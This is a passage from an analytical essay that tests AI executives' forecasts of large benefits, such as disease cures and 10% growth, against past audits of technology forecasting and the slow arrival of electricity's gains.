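# How reliable are the forecasts of great benefits used to justify racing toward AI?

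## The promised benefits of AI and their place in the case for speed

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI), and governments that want them to succeed, expect it to bring cures for most diseases, scientific progress several times faster than today's, and economic growth of 10% a year. Many of these statements are benefit forecasts, which claim that a technology will bring a stated gain, of a stated size, by a stated time. If the forecast gains are large and near, every year of slower development seems to mean lives and income lost, and people become more willing to accept the dangers of moving fast. Some then favour racing, which means developing AI faster than they otherwise would in order to get there before a rival. The strength of this argument depends on how reliable the forecasts are.

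### The promises

The best-known forecast comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) that AI "could cure most major diseases in the next 5–10 years" and greatly speed up economic growth. The essay is mostly a plea to slow AI development, so not everyone who makes the forecast wants to race.

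The claim goes back to 2024, when Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* counted the 5 to 10 years from the arrival of what he calls powerful AI, a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, able to work alone for days or weeks, and running in millions of copies. He thought this could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. The September version counts from now, although *Policy on the AI Exponential*, another 2026 essay by Amodei, still put powerful AI a year or two away if current trends held. Counting from its arrival gives cures between 2032 and 2038, compared with 2031 to 2036 in the September sentence. Dropping the condition matters more than the small shift in dates, because a reader of the September sentence cannot tell that the forecast depends on another forecast, about when powerful AI will arrive.

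Amodei estimates that about one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR or mRNA vaccines, drives more than half of all progress in biology. The same few researchers often make these discoveries, and some could have come much earlier. Biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, for example, but took another 25 years to realize it could be used for gene editing. He infers that a shortage of talent limits discovery, and guesses that powerful AI would raise the rate at least tenfold, fitting 50 to 100 years' worth of progress into 5 to 10. He then lists what he thinks biologists would have achieved in those 50 to 100 years without powerful AI, including treatment or prevention of nearly all natural infectious disease, the elimination of most cancer, and a human lifespan of 150 years. He acknowledges that the list is "not based on any rigorous methodology".

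Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind and won a Nobel Prize for work on predicting protein structures, is just as hopeful. When an interviewer asked him in April 2025 whether AI could end all disease, he answered, "I think that's within reach. Maybe within the next decade or so" (Business Today, 2025). In a Stanford conversation published in June 2026, he said he expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches human ability in every area, around 2030 (McDowell, 2026). He estimated that its impact would be ten times that of the Industrial Revolution and would arrive ten times faster.

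In June 2025 Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that he expected systems capable of novel insights in 2026, perhaps robots doing real-world tasks in 2027, and "wildly abundant" intelligence and energy in the 2030s. That September he wrote that with 10 gigawatts of computing power AI could maybe work out how to cure cancer, "so let's go build". The post accompanied a planned investment of $100 billion by the chipmaker Nvidia, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman says scaling up compute is the "literal key" to OpenAI's revenue growth*. By October 2026 he was more modest, hoping for a candidate treatment for one major disease within a couple of years, with testing and regulatory review still to follow, according to EconoTimes' *Sam Altman Hopes AI Will Produce Disease Treatment Candidate Within Years* (2026). Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was bolder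 two weeks later. TechSpot's *OpenAI president says AI could make death a choice* (2026) quotes him promising "real significant strides" in curing disease over the next 12 to 18 months.

The US government has its own forecast. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a programme to apply AI to federal scientific data. His order, the White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), promises to "dramatically accelerate scientific discovery" but gives no figure. The Department of Energy, which runs the programme, wants to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within ten years (McKenzie, 2025). Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science, repeated the goal in June 2026, according to Nextgov's *Energy expects Genesis Mission will double R&D productivity in coming decade* (2026). The order requires yearly reports on measurable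 scientific advances, but it doesn't define a measure of scientific productivity. Without one, nobody can tell in 2035 whether productivity has doubled.

Some of the forecasters now find the promises embarrassing. In August 2026, Amodei wrote that "we haven't yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world". That same month, Altman mocked people in the field who offer the public a cure for cancer in return for power. The New World's *OpenAI chief Sam Altman slaps down... OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2026) quotes both remarks alongside Altman's own sentence about the 10 gigawatts.

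### The argument for speed

People seldom set the argument out in full. John Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, came close when he put it to Amodei as a question in his podcast *A Cheeky Pint with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2025). If AI could bring growth of 10% a year, he asked, might the big risk not be that regulation slows it and a lot of human welfare never materialises? Spelled out, the reasoning has five premises:

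1. The benefits of advanced AI are very large.
2. They will come soon, within years rather than generations.
3. They depend on AI at the frontier, that is, on systems more capable than today's.
4. Slowing down forfeits them.
5. They outweigh the risk that going faster adds.

Whether the benefits are large and near is an empirical question, and one way to test the answer is to check how similar forecasts have turned out. The other premises in the case for speed need separate support, and the AI leaders themselves disagree about them.

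Hassabis and Amodei differ on how much of AI's medical benefit depends on general systems. Hassabis told his Stanford audience that, given a magic wand, he would have built AGI in something like CERN, the European physics laboratory, and that it might then have arrived ten years later. He said society would not have had to wait for the benefits, because researchers could have used parts of the work along the way to build specialised systems for particular diseases. Amodei instead describes a virtual biologist that designs and directs experiments and invents new methods, and he calls it a misconception to picture only a tool for analysing data. Such a biologist would need a general and very capable system. Slowing frontier development would therefore delay most of the medical benefit if Amodei is right, but only part of it if Hassabis is.

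The word "forfeits" in premise 4 could mean losing the benefits of AI forever or getting them later. Amodei writes that not building the technology "deprives humanity of benefits", which is true if it is never built. If it is built more slowly, humanity loses the benefits it would have had during the delay, and people who die in that time never receive them. Amodei writes that he feels the urgency personally, and his father died of a disease for which a cure came only a few years later.

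Amodei and Collison disagree on the final premise. Amodei answered that he would take 9% growth instead of 10% if the difference bought insurance against AI's dangers, some of which in his view threaten humanity as a whole. This looks like a small sacrifice. An economy growing at 10% a year is 2.6 times as large after a decade, and one growing at 9% reaches the same size about a year later. But these are round numbers from a conversation, and safety could reduce growth by much more or much less than one percentage point. His answer also assumes the optimistic forecast is right, and the sacrifice looks small because the expected growth is so high.

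National security is a separate argument for speed, and someone who dismisses every medical forecast could still find it persuasive. Amodei compares a country three years behind in AI to an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines of the Second World War, and he wants democracies to hold the lead over authoritarian states, above all China. Politicians tend to combine this argument with the promised benefits. In one sentence of his order, Trump promises faster discovery, stronger national security and American technological dominance.

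### The links in a benefit forecast

Altman's expectation of novel insights in 2026 is a capability forecast, a claim about what a technology will be able to do, whether or not anyone gains from it. A benefit forecast depends on more conditions. For example, the claim that AI will eliminate most cancer within ten years requires AI to be able to find treatments that work, which is the capability step. Adoption then requires regulators to approve the treatments and hospitals to use them. The gain must also be as large as promised and arrive by the date given. Who receives the benefit matters too, since a cure that only rich countries can buy would not help most of the world's patients.

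A forecast of this kind comes true only if all five of its links hold. Even if someone gives each link an 80% chance, provided that the earlier ones hold, the chance that the whole forecast comes true is only 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Leaving a link out of the estimate has the same effect as giving it a 100% chance.

The later links can be checked against the forecasters' own evidence. Amodei says cancer death rates have fallen by about 2% a year for decades, a pace that he says would eliminate most cancer within the century. He thinks reductions of 95% or more are possible. A 2% annual fall would reduce death rates by 64% over 50 years and 87% over 100. Reaching 95% would take almost 150 years at that pace, so his figure requires treatments that improve on the trend as well as bring its gains forward. As for who benefits, he concedes that fully eradicating infectious diseases depends on poverty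 and inequality. Hassabis notes that drug companies neglect some diseases of poor countries because treating them is unprofitable. He hopes that much cheaper drug discovery would let his own company treat such diseases at no profit.

AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, quickly became useful to scientists, but medicines based on it have been slower to arrive. Some fifty years of laboratory work had yielded about 150,000 protein structures, and Hassabis recalls that most people thought a machine-learning solution was still 10 or 20 years off. The program then predicted 200 million structures in one year, according to CBS News' *What's next in artificial intelligence according to a tech visionary*. DeepMind gave them away, and Hassabis counts three million researchers in 190 countries who use them. Fortune (2026) reported in February 2026 that Isomorphic Labs,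 the sister company meant to turn the method into drugs, had cancer drugs only in preclinical testing, the stage before human trials, and hoped to begin clinical trials by the end of the year. Someone could therefore have correctly forecast AlphaFold's success with protein structures and still been wrong to expect an Isomorphic cancer drug in human trials by the start of 2026.

Hassabis's decade, counted from April 2025, still has more than eight years to run. But Amodei says a drug candidate typically takes 7 to 8 years to get through the regulatory pipeline. At that pace, a drug that enters trials at the end of 2026 would reach patients in about 2034, leaving time for only one round of attempts at diseases that usually take several. Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect any effect. Approval goes faster when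 something works well, as when regulators cleared the mRNA COVID vaccines in nine months. He still expects AI to "jam or overload" the approval system unless governments reform it.

### Terms for judging a forecast

A forecast of how long AI-designed drugs will take to develop depends on the reference class, the set of similar past cases whose outcomes one uses to predict a new one. The forecast is 7 to 8 years if the reference class is ordinary drug candidates and nine months if it is the COVID vaccines. Neither choice is absurd, but the vaccines were developed in an emergency with government backing, and a forecaster who picks the fastest case on record should have a reason to think the new case resembles it.

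People usually compare AI as a whole with other general-purpose technologies, which most of the economy uses, which keep improving, and which prompt further inventions. Electricity is the standard example. Hassabis calls AI "maybe the general purpose technology". If so, AI should have a diffusion lag, the time between a working technology and its wide, productive use. During that time the technology works as its inventors said it would, but the promised gains are still missing because firms, hospitals and public bodies have not yet reorganized their work around it.

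Forecasts are well calibrated if events happen about as often as their stated probabilities imply. For example, it should rain on about seven in ten of the days when a weather service announces a 70% chance of rain. The AI leaders' forecasts are hard to score for calibration because they contain almost no probabilities. The leaders say that AI "could" cure most diseases, or that the end of disease is "maybe" within reach, and no outcome would prove either statement wrong. Brockman's promise has a deadline, between November 2027 and May 2028, but people will be able to argue about what counts as a significant stride.

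Forecasts can also be imprecise or biased. If twenty treatments are each predicted to arrive in a certain year, and they come five years early about as often as five years late, the predictions are imprecise but right on average. If nearly all the treatments come about eight years late, the predictions are biased, however closely they agree. Averaging many forecasts reduces imprecision but not bias. Someone weighing benefits against risks can therefore use an imprecise forecast as a best guess with a wide margin of error, but has to discount a biased one first, by an amount drawn from a reference class.

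Leaving out a step that a benefit depends on biases the forecast, because it can only make the benefit look more likely than it is. The way forecasts reach the public can also create bias. Suppose ten honest experts make estimates that scatter evenly around the truth, and investors and ministers repeat the most exciting one. Even though none of the experts exaggerated, the estimate the public hears will usually be too high.

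## How lists of old technology predictions scored

The simplest way to check forecasts is to take an old list whose deadlines have passed and count how many came true. Few people have done this for technology, and fewer still for forecasts that looked more than ten years ahead. The share of these long-range forecasts graded as correct ranges from 14% to 76%. Much of that gap comes from differences in what the graders counted as success.

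### A hundred predictions from 1967

In 1967 Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist turned futurist, and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which lists 100 technical innovations they thought very likely before the end of the century. Albright asked eight experts from industry and universities to grade the list for *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002). Each expert graded alone, using a five-point scale from "Bingo" down to "What?", as in "What were they thinking?" A prediction passed if its average grade was at least "Okay", the second-best mark.

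*Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reports that about 45 of the 100 forecasts passed. The judges gave some of their best marks to forecasts of pervasive computer use in business and satellite broadcasts direct to people's homes, and some of their worst to forecasts of human hibernation and nuclear explosives for mining.

Albright sorted the predictions into nine fields, and accuracy differed widely between them. About 80% of the predictions on computers and communication were correct, but in every other field, including health and biotechnology, the figure was below about 50%. Albright attributes the difference to the underlying electronics, which by 1967 had long been getting better and cheaper, so forecasters could extend a trend that was already visible.

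Kahn and Wiener may have been overconfident. They gave no probabilities for individual items, but wrote that a responsible person could argue for the "great likelihood" of each, and that they would "probably agree with about 90-95 per cent of these estimates". Muehlhauser interprets this to mean that they expected 90 to 95 of the innovations to arrive. As support, he cites a second list in the book, of 25 less likely innovations, which they called even-money bets "give or take a factor of five". That range goes up to odds of five to one, or 83%, so they must have thought the main list likelier still. On this reading, they expected twice as many innovations as arrived. People with no training in forecasting do better on hard general-knowledge questions, getting 70% to 80% right when they say they are 90% sure. But Kahn and Wiener also wrote that they were not trying to predict "any particular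 aspect of the future", and Muehlhauser accepts that other readings are possible.

### Military technologies for 2020

Kott and Perconti (2018) got a much better result in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*. Working at the US Army Research Laboratory, they collected 81 statements about the weapons and equipment of 2020 from five sources from the 1990s, including a think-tank report, a magazine article and a thriller. Ten senior Army scientists scored the statements from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), and the average was 0.76.

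Statements about information technologies again scored higher. The 38 about sensing, command systems and cyber and electronic warfare averaged 0.87, while the 43 about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65, a gap that would rarely arise by chance. Statements about weapons for firing at visible targets scored lowest, at 0.50.

Kott and Perconti scored generously, counting a statement as entirely true if anyone in a technologically developed country had built and qualified a working system, put one on sale, or used one even experimentally. A robot scout that one army had tried out would therefore count as much as one that every army relied on. They chose this rule because whether an army buys a weapon in quantity depends on wars and politics as well as on engineering. The list pooled several forecasters, so it also included some contradictory statements. One forecast was that an aerial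 gunship would carry an electromagnetic gun and another was that no ground or air platform would have one, which made it almost certain that one of the two would be right.

The test was harsh in other ways. Kott and Perconti removed the forecasters' caveats, turning "possible, if research goes well" into a flat assertion, and they published their scores two years before the deadline. Even so, their score of 0.76 measures whether the predicted technologies exist, not whether they changed how armies fight.

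### Larger samples

Analysts at the Tauri Group, a consultancy that later became part of BryceTech, scored hundreds of forecasts for the US Department of Defense. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) reported on about 300 of them in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*. A forecast succeeded if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted year, so one made in 1990 for 2000 passed if the event came between 1997 and 2003. About 38% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared with 14% of longer ones.

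Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts based on measured trends were more accurate than those based on opinion. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, and quantitative methods were best for predicting when. Forecasts about computing and robotics were more accurate than those about other technologies, though the data didn't show why. In 2012 the same group enlarged the sample. New Space Economy, a trade publication, reports that the analysts extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and verified 1,055, and that six of eight forecasting methods beat a random guess.

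Neither sample consisted mainly of long-term forecasts, so Open Philanthropy, the foundation where Muehlhauser worked, paid for a third study. In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, Mullins (2018) applied the 30% rule to 435 forecasts that looked ten or more years ahead, drawn from well-known documents such as *The Year 2000* and the Club of Rome's *Limits to Growth*.

| Forecasts in Mullins's sample | Number | Successful |
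|---|---|---|
| **By method** | | |
| Quantitative trends | 80 | 48% |
| Qualitative trends | 37 | 41% |
| Models | 109 | 38% |
| Scenarios | 133 | 30% |
| Expert opinion | 61 | 16% |
| **By subject** | | |
| Demographics | 135 | 41% |
| Technology | 128 | 37% |
| Economy | 91 | 18% |
| **By length** | | |
| 10 years | 47 | 34% |
| 11–20 years | 128 | 33% |
| More than 20 years | 260 | 36% |

The long forecasts did as well as the shorter ones, but the 30% rule helped them because it allows a 30-year forecast an error of nine years and a ten-year forecast an error of only three.

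The ranking of methods is weaker than it looks because it partly reflects differences between a handful of documents. Nearly all the expert opinions came from one 1964 study by the RAND Corporation, and all the qualitative trends came from one NASA report. Among the quantitative documents, success rates ranged from 20% for a United Nations study of agriculture to 68% for another NASA report.

Mullins concludes that every method beat an uninformed guess, which would have succeeded 21% of the time. But expert opinion succeeded only 17% of the time once Mullins had removed some extreme cases. The statistical test could only have shown that a method was worse than guessing. It didn't show that expert opinion was worse, perhaps because there were so few forecasts, but that doesn't mean expert opinion was better.

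Mullins reports, as do Fye and colleagues, that forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late. This doesn't show that forecasters of new technology are unbiased, because nobody can calculate a timing error for an event that never happened. Mullins's timing figures cover 236 events that happened, out of 423 forecasts in the statistical analysis. They leave out the most optimistic forecasts, those whose inventions never came, such as the study's example of a forecast that flying cars would be commonplace by 2010. Some of the missing forecasts concerned population or trade and were not hopeful claims about inventions, so one can't count them all as too optimistic.

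### Reasons to distrust the scores

In a later review for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser wrote that it is hard to learn much of value from studies like these. He advised against drawing major conclusions from the Mullins study he had commissioned.

His first complaint is vague wording. The RAND forecasters of 1964 expected "general immunization" against bacterial and viral diseases by 2000. They might have meant a single vaccine against everything, or a range of vaccines that most people could get. Vaccines against particular diseases had existed since the early 1900s, so Mullins's researchers assumed they were misreading the forecast. The RAND forecasters also predicted a central data store with "wide access". The decade in which this came true depends on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of people.

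Vague wording also lets hindsight bias the grading. A judge who has used the internet will easily read it into an old sentence about data storage. This could partly explain why computing predictions scored best in the audits, since computers have spread so widely that almost any loose prediction about them now looks correct.

Muehlhauser also points out that a hit rate means little without the forecasters' probabilities. A forecaster who is right half the time is perfectly calibrated if they were 50% sure of each prediction, but badly overconfident if they were 90% sure. The audits don't establish how hard the predictions were either, and a forecaster can score highly by making only safe ones, such as that the world will still have more than five billion people in ten years. Muehlhauser would like to compare each forecast with a naive method, such as a straight extension of the trend or a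 contemporary poll, but nobody recorded such a baseline for most old lists. He doesn't find Fye and Mullins's random-guess benchmarks convincing.

The scores also depend on which forecasts were selected. Mullins found 761 forecasts specific enough to assess but could verify only 57% of them. Kott and Perconti excluded statements that were too vague. The documents come from governments, large institutes and famous authors, and nobody knows whether forgotten forecasts were better or worse. Kott and Perconti also point out that nobody counted the technologies that arrived without a forecast, which may be the largest gap.

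Muehlhauser thinks the psychologist Philip Tetlock's work comes closest to avoiding these faults. Tetlock asked experts precisely worded questions and had them answer with probabilities. Their accuracy fell towards chance about five years out, though by less than Muehlhauser had expected. But the questions were about topics such as elections and defence budgets rather than inventions.

None of the overall percentages is therefore a very reliable estimate of how often technology forecasts come true. The finding that information technology forecasts scored highest is more reliable, because three groups of graders reached it using different lists and different rules.

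### Forecasts from measured costs

Cost forecasts allow a cleaner test because a cost is a number, so nobody has to argue afterwards about what the forecast meant. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) tested such forecasts for 53 technologies, from transistors and DNA sequencing to polystyrene and Japanese beer. They picked a past date and extended the cost trend from there, using only the previous six years of costs. Repeating this for every possible starting year gave 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead.

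Their method treats progress as a random walk with drift. Each year the logarithm of the cost changes by a steady amount, the drift, plus a random shock. The forecast for τ years ahead is today's logarithm plus τ times the average yearly change over the last m years. It can go wrong because shocks pile up, and because a few years of data give a poor estimate of the drift. Together these make the average squared error grow roughly in proportion to

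τ + τ²/m.

With m = 5, the expression equals 10 for a forecast five years ahead and 100 for one 20 years ahead. The typical error is the square root of this value, so it is about three times as large at 20 years as at five. The real errors grew at close to this rate, so a forecaster can use the formula to estimate how wrong a cost forecast is likely to be.

Farmer and Lafond found no significant bias in forecasts up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, progress was slightly slower than the trend implied, although fewer technologies had records long enough for the test. Their choice of technologies also favours the method, because they began with 66 and dropped 13 whose costs were not clearly falling, including nuclear electricity, whose costs had risen. They had the full record when they made that selection, but a forecaster in the early years of nuclear power could not have known to exclude it.

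A watt of solar capacity cost about $1,910 in 1956 and $0.82 in 2013, both in 2013 dollars. The price fell by about 10% a year from 1980, but experts kept expecting the fall to slow down. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compared the actual 2019 costs of six energy technologies, including solar, with earlier forecasts from expert surveys and from models that extend trends. The models' ranges contained the true cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, but both experts and models were too pessimistic. The central forecasts were too high for five of the six technologies, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, an account from CMCC, the institute of one of the researchers. The researchers suspect that government policy and market changes sped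 up progress across the whole energy sector. They warn against generalising from six related technologies over at most ten years.

The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir told Quartz that experts "risk getting laughed out of the room" if they predict an 80% fall in costs in ten years, even though solar had shown that it can happen. This social pressure may explain why experts were too cautious about a trend they knew well. A company raising money for AI faces pressure to be optimistic, so the pessimism of solar experts is no reason to think that AI leaders are also too pessimistic.

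Trends in adoption are harder to extend than trends in cost. Farmer and Lafond noted that simple extrapolation would give solar 20% of the world's energy consumption by 2027, whereas an optimistic International Energy Agency scenario had solar panels supplying 16% of electricity in 2050. Solar supplied about 7% of the world's electricity in 2024, so the extrapolation will prove far too high. The models that energy planners rely on have mostly made the opposite error, underestimating how fast renewable power would spread, as *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (2022) notes. *Probabilities of reaching required diffusion of granular energy technologies in European countries* (2025) attributes the difficulty of forecasting adoption partly to non-technical factors that vary from country to country.

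A brand-new technology has no cost record to extend, and experts do badly when asked directly for future costs. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026) describes a method in which researchers instead ask experts how complex the design is and how much customisation it needs, then look up how quickly costs fell for older technologies with similar traits. In tests on onshore wind and two kinds of solar power, the projected ranges overlapped with 83% to 100% of actual costs. Forecasters of AI's benefits could similarly ask specialists what steps a treatment would have to go through, then look up how long those steps have taken before.

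### From inventions to benefits

A hit rate counts every invention equally, even though some benefit society far more than others. In Albright's audit, for example, satellite television and business computers count as one success each. Suppose a forecaster predicts ten inventions, one worth 100 units to society and nine worth 1 unit each. If only the nine small ones arrive, the hit rate is 90% but society gets 8% of the promised value, while if only the big one arrives, the hit rate is 10% and society gets 92%.

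Even a correct prediction usually leaves out how much good the invention will do. Kahn and Wiener predicted that businesses everywhere would use computers, and the judges rightly gave them credit. The judges could have done the same whether computers doubled output per worker or barely changed it. Kott and Perconti recommend that future audits assess only whether a technology is ready, because adoption and impact also depend on markets and competition. That makes sense for planning military research, but anyone deciding how much danger to accept in return for AI's benefits needs to know about adoption and impact.

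Optimists can point out that the audits don't count inventions nobody predicted, so a list could score badly while unforeseen technologies brought large gains. AI might likewise disappoint on cancer and still help in an area nobody has mentioned. But nobody can estimate the size or date of a gain that hasn't been described, so such gains can't support the claim that a particular delay would cause a particular number of deaths.

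Few audits check anything beyond whether a technology was invented. TechCast, a forecasting project, predicts when technologies will reach 30% adoption in industrialised countries. Kott and Perconti cite TechCast's checks, which found that forecasts made ten years ahead had an average error of between three years in one direction and one year in the other. That is impressive if it holds up, but TechCast judged its own forecasts, apparently using expert opinion about how far adoption had got. The closest thing to an audit of the size of benefits is Mullins's set of 91 forecasts about the economy, which did worse than those on any other subject.

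Economic growth can be forecast with some success if the forecaster gives a range. *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Lunsford and West, 2021) tested statistical models' forecasts of growth in output per person and in labour productivity, up to 50 years ahead and across many countries. In the median country, several of the models produced ranges that were meant to contain the outcome 68% of the time and did so roughly that often. But these models project from past growth, so their record doesn't support a forecast that AI will bring growth of 10% a year, which would be a break with that past.

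### AI as software, and its benefits as medicine

The audits should encourage optimists, because AI is an information technology, and forecasts about information technologies scored about 80% in Albright's audit and 0.87 in Kott and Perconti's. If Albright is right that steady improvement in the underlying electronics explains this success, AI has the same advantage because it runs on the same kind of hardware. Forecasts of AI capabilities therefore belong to the more reliable group, though earlier AI forecasts have a mixed record.

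Many of the promised benefits, such as cures, longer lives and abundant energy, depend on human bodies, factories and power plants. In Albright's audit, forecasts in health and in biotechnology each scored below about 50%. Kott and Perconti cite a study in which health forecasts did better. Of 18 scenarios for mental health care written in 1981, 13 had turned out right by 2011. But half of the 18 were predictions that something would not happen, which are usually easier to get right.

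Forecasts about information technologies, the class that includes AI, scored better than those about physical technologies, but this makes little difference to a benefit forecast because it applies to only one link. If Kott and Perconti's scores are treated as rough probabilities, replacing the 80% for the capability link in the earlier five-link example with their 87% for information technologies raises the forecast's chance from 33% to 36%. Using their 65% for physical technologies lowers it to 27%. The higher score helps more with benefits that people can get almost entirely through software, such as translation or tutoring, because fewer of the later links involve laboratories or clinics.

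Amodei would object that AI will change the physical fields themselves. If millions of virtual biologists do the research, the slow progress of human biologists is the wrong reference class. This may be true, but the audits contain no case of software taking over the work of a whole science, so they can't be used to support or refute it.

Cost trends give a more specific reason for caution. Solar experts wrongly expected a long, steady trend to weaken, and simply extending it would have produced better forecasts. The equivalent in medicine is to assume that cancer death rates will keep falling by about 2% a year, or 18% over a decade. Trends do sometimes speed up, as the trend in energy costs did before 2019, but the record of trend forecasts supports the 18%. Any case for the much faster fall that Amodei expects has to rest on evidence about AI and medicine.

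## Late benefits from electricity and computing

Kahn and Wiener correctly predicted in 1967 that businesses would come to depend on computers, but twenty years later economists still couldn't find the resulting gain in the productivity statistics. Factory owners had waited even longer for electricity to pay off. Both technologies have records long enough for historians to follow them from the working invention, where most audits stop, to the measured benefit.

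### Predictions about electricity

In July 1892, the inventor Elihu Thomson, whose company became part of General Electric that year, wrote in *Future Electrical Development* that telegraphy "promises no great revolutions", but he hoped that ships might soon signal "a mile or so" through fog without wires. He was right about the direction and timing but greatly underestimated the range. Guglielmo Marconi was sending wireless messages within five years, and by the end of 1907 his company ran a service across the Atlantic.

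He was too hopeful about electric railways. In an undated newspaper report, *Electricity Taking the Place of Steam*, he expected electricity to run the large lines between cities "in the near future". Many European and Japanese main lines did become electric, mostly decades later, but American railways largely switched from steam to diesel. He was cautious about home heating. According to another undated report, *Demand for Bigger Dynamos*, he doubted that people would heat their houses extensively with electricity unless engineers found a much less wasteful way of generating it from coal.

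In February 1894, a New York correspondent wrote in the Baltimore Sun's *Electricity in 1900* that electric lighting, heating and cooking would transform daily life before the new century. The transformation came decades later than predicted. Only 35% of Americans had electricity at home at the start of the 1920s, according to Gizmodo, and the World Economic Forum's *Life in 2018, as predicted by people in 1918* (2018) puts the share of homes at half by 1925.

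In October 1907 Thomas Edison announced that he had perfected a storage battery for vehicles. "The horse is doomed," he told reporters, and he expected to have the batteries on sale by the end of December. *Edison's New Marvel*, a newspaper account, adds that if he was right, horses would be gone from the streets of New York in three years. He promised in the Auckland Star's *Momentous Invention* (1907) that everyone who owned a horse would soon be able to afford a car. Horses did disappear from city streets and ordinary families did buy cars, but the cars ran on petrol. A National Park Service plaque, recorded in the Historical Marker Database, says that Edison's battery sold well in other industries but never caught on in cars as he had intended. The most prolific American maker of electric cars built only 13,000 between 1907 and 1939, according to the IEEE History Center (2025).

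Edison therefore forecast a real benefit but credited it to the wrong technology. If he had finished his battery ten years later, city dwellers would have lost little, because Ford's Model T gave them cheap transport anyway. An estimate of what people would lose from a delay has to allow for such substitutes.

Forecasts about daily life predicted new devices more reliably than their effects. In a 1912 interview quoted in the Thomas A. Edison Papers' *Edison's Speculations on the Future*, Edison said that electricity would make the housewife "a domestic engineer" instead of a drudge. Electric appliances spread, but the historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan found that they saved women much less time than one would expect, partly because standards of cleanliness rose.

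In 1921 Charles Steinmetz, General Electric's best-known engineer, described the homes of 2021, with thermostats that controlled both heating and cooling, ovens that switched themselves off, and concerts delivered by wire or radio. All of these arrived, most of them long before 2021. He also thought electricity would become too cheap to meter, but utilities still meter it. According to the NZ Herald, newspapers in 1923 reported his forecast that by 2023 nobody would have to work more than four hours a day. Working hours fell over the century, but a full-time job still takes about eight hours a day.

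These examples can't show how often forecasts came true, because people mostly reprint old forecasts that look uncannily right or very silly. But the examples do suggest where informed forecasters went wrong. They usually got the direction of change right. They expected change too soon when it depended on wiring millions of homes, and they exaggerated most when they moved from predicting what a machine would do to predicting how people would live.

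### Forecasts that helped to sell electricity

Many of the forecasters had something to sell. *Electrical futures past* (Gooday, 2005) describes several of them. When Edison announced in October 1878 that he had an electric lamp soft enough for the home, gas shares fell sharply. Two years later he still had no reliable lamp. In the summer of 1880 he told newspapers that he had removed "all the obstacles", but that October, in an article titled "The success of the electric light", he admitted that he had not yet delivered the light. Homes and offices could not buy it until 1882, when it cost far more than gaslight.

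Edison's competitors learned to be vaguer about dates. St George Lane-Fox, a British inventor with lighting patents of his own, told a London audience in 1882 that a public supply would light their homes at "probably" a twelfth of the cost of gas, but he didn't say when. In 1890, when Edison's company needed customers to want more than lamps, his senior electrician, Arthur Kennelly, wrote a magazine article about electric burglar alarms, carpet sweepers and coffee urns. James Gordon, a consultant looking for new projects, wrote in 1892 that "most manual labour will become unnecessary".

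*How They Won the Market* (Wengenroth, 1993) explains that electricity could at first hardly compete with established steam power on energy costs. Supporters of electric motors therefore turned to social benefits, hoping that small motors would save craft workshops from competition with large factories. Instead, mass production in large electrified factories became the norm in the 1920s.

In 1891 the *Spectator* complained that scientific authorities were building "conjectural possibilities" on discoveries they only half understood. The next year the physicist William Crookes predicted wireless telegraphy, which soon arrived, and suggested in the same article that electricians might control the weather and abolish London's fogs. The editor William Stead ridiculed him for the weather suggestion, and Crookes avoided such speculation afterwards. A reader in 1892 would have had trouble telling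 which forecast was sound, since both came from the same eminent physicist.

Gooday thinks the exaggerations helped bring about the electrified homes they described by encouraging householders to invest in electricity. He isn't concerned with how accurate they were, and he doesn't measure their effect. But the effect is plausible, and it means that a sales pitch can sometimes come true because people believe it. This applies only to adoption, though. Advertising can persuade a family to install electric light, but the prosperity and equality that the same writers promised depended on much more than sales.

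Edison's view of cars also changed with his business. In an earlier interview, when horseless carriages were still a novelty, he said petrol engines looked more promising than batteries. By 1907 he was making 300 batteries a week. He may have changed his mind because his battery had improved, but someone judging his forecast would have wanted to know that he manufactured batteries.

### Why factories took forty years

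In 1990 the economic historian Paul David gave the best-known explanation of why electricity's benefits came late, and he returned to it in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000). Edison introduced central power stations for lighting in 1881, but at the end of that decade electric motors supplied less than 0.5% of the mechanical power in American manufacturing. Their share was about 5% in 1899 and 11% in 1904, and it didn't pass half until around 1920.

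In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long iron or steel shaft that hung from the ceiling, and leather belts carried the motion from the shaft to each machine. Warren Devine describes the system in *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983). All the shafts turned all day, however few machines were in use, and a broken shaft could stop a whole room. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. Electricity changed this arrangement in three steps:

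1. **A motor turned the old shafts.** Owners removed the steam engine and left everything else in place. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, a single motor drove 1,200 looms through the existing belts. The owners could now use power from a distant river, but work inside the mill went on as before.
2. **Each group of machines got its own motor.** Shorter shafts wasted less energy, and a factory could run one department without running them all. Owners often added these motors to equipment they already had.
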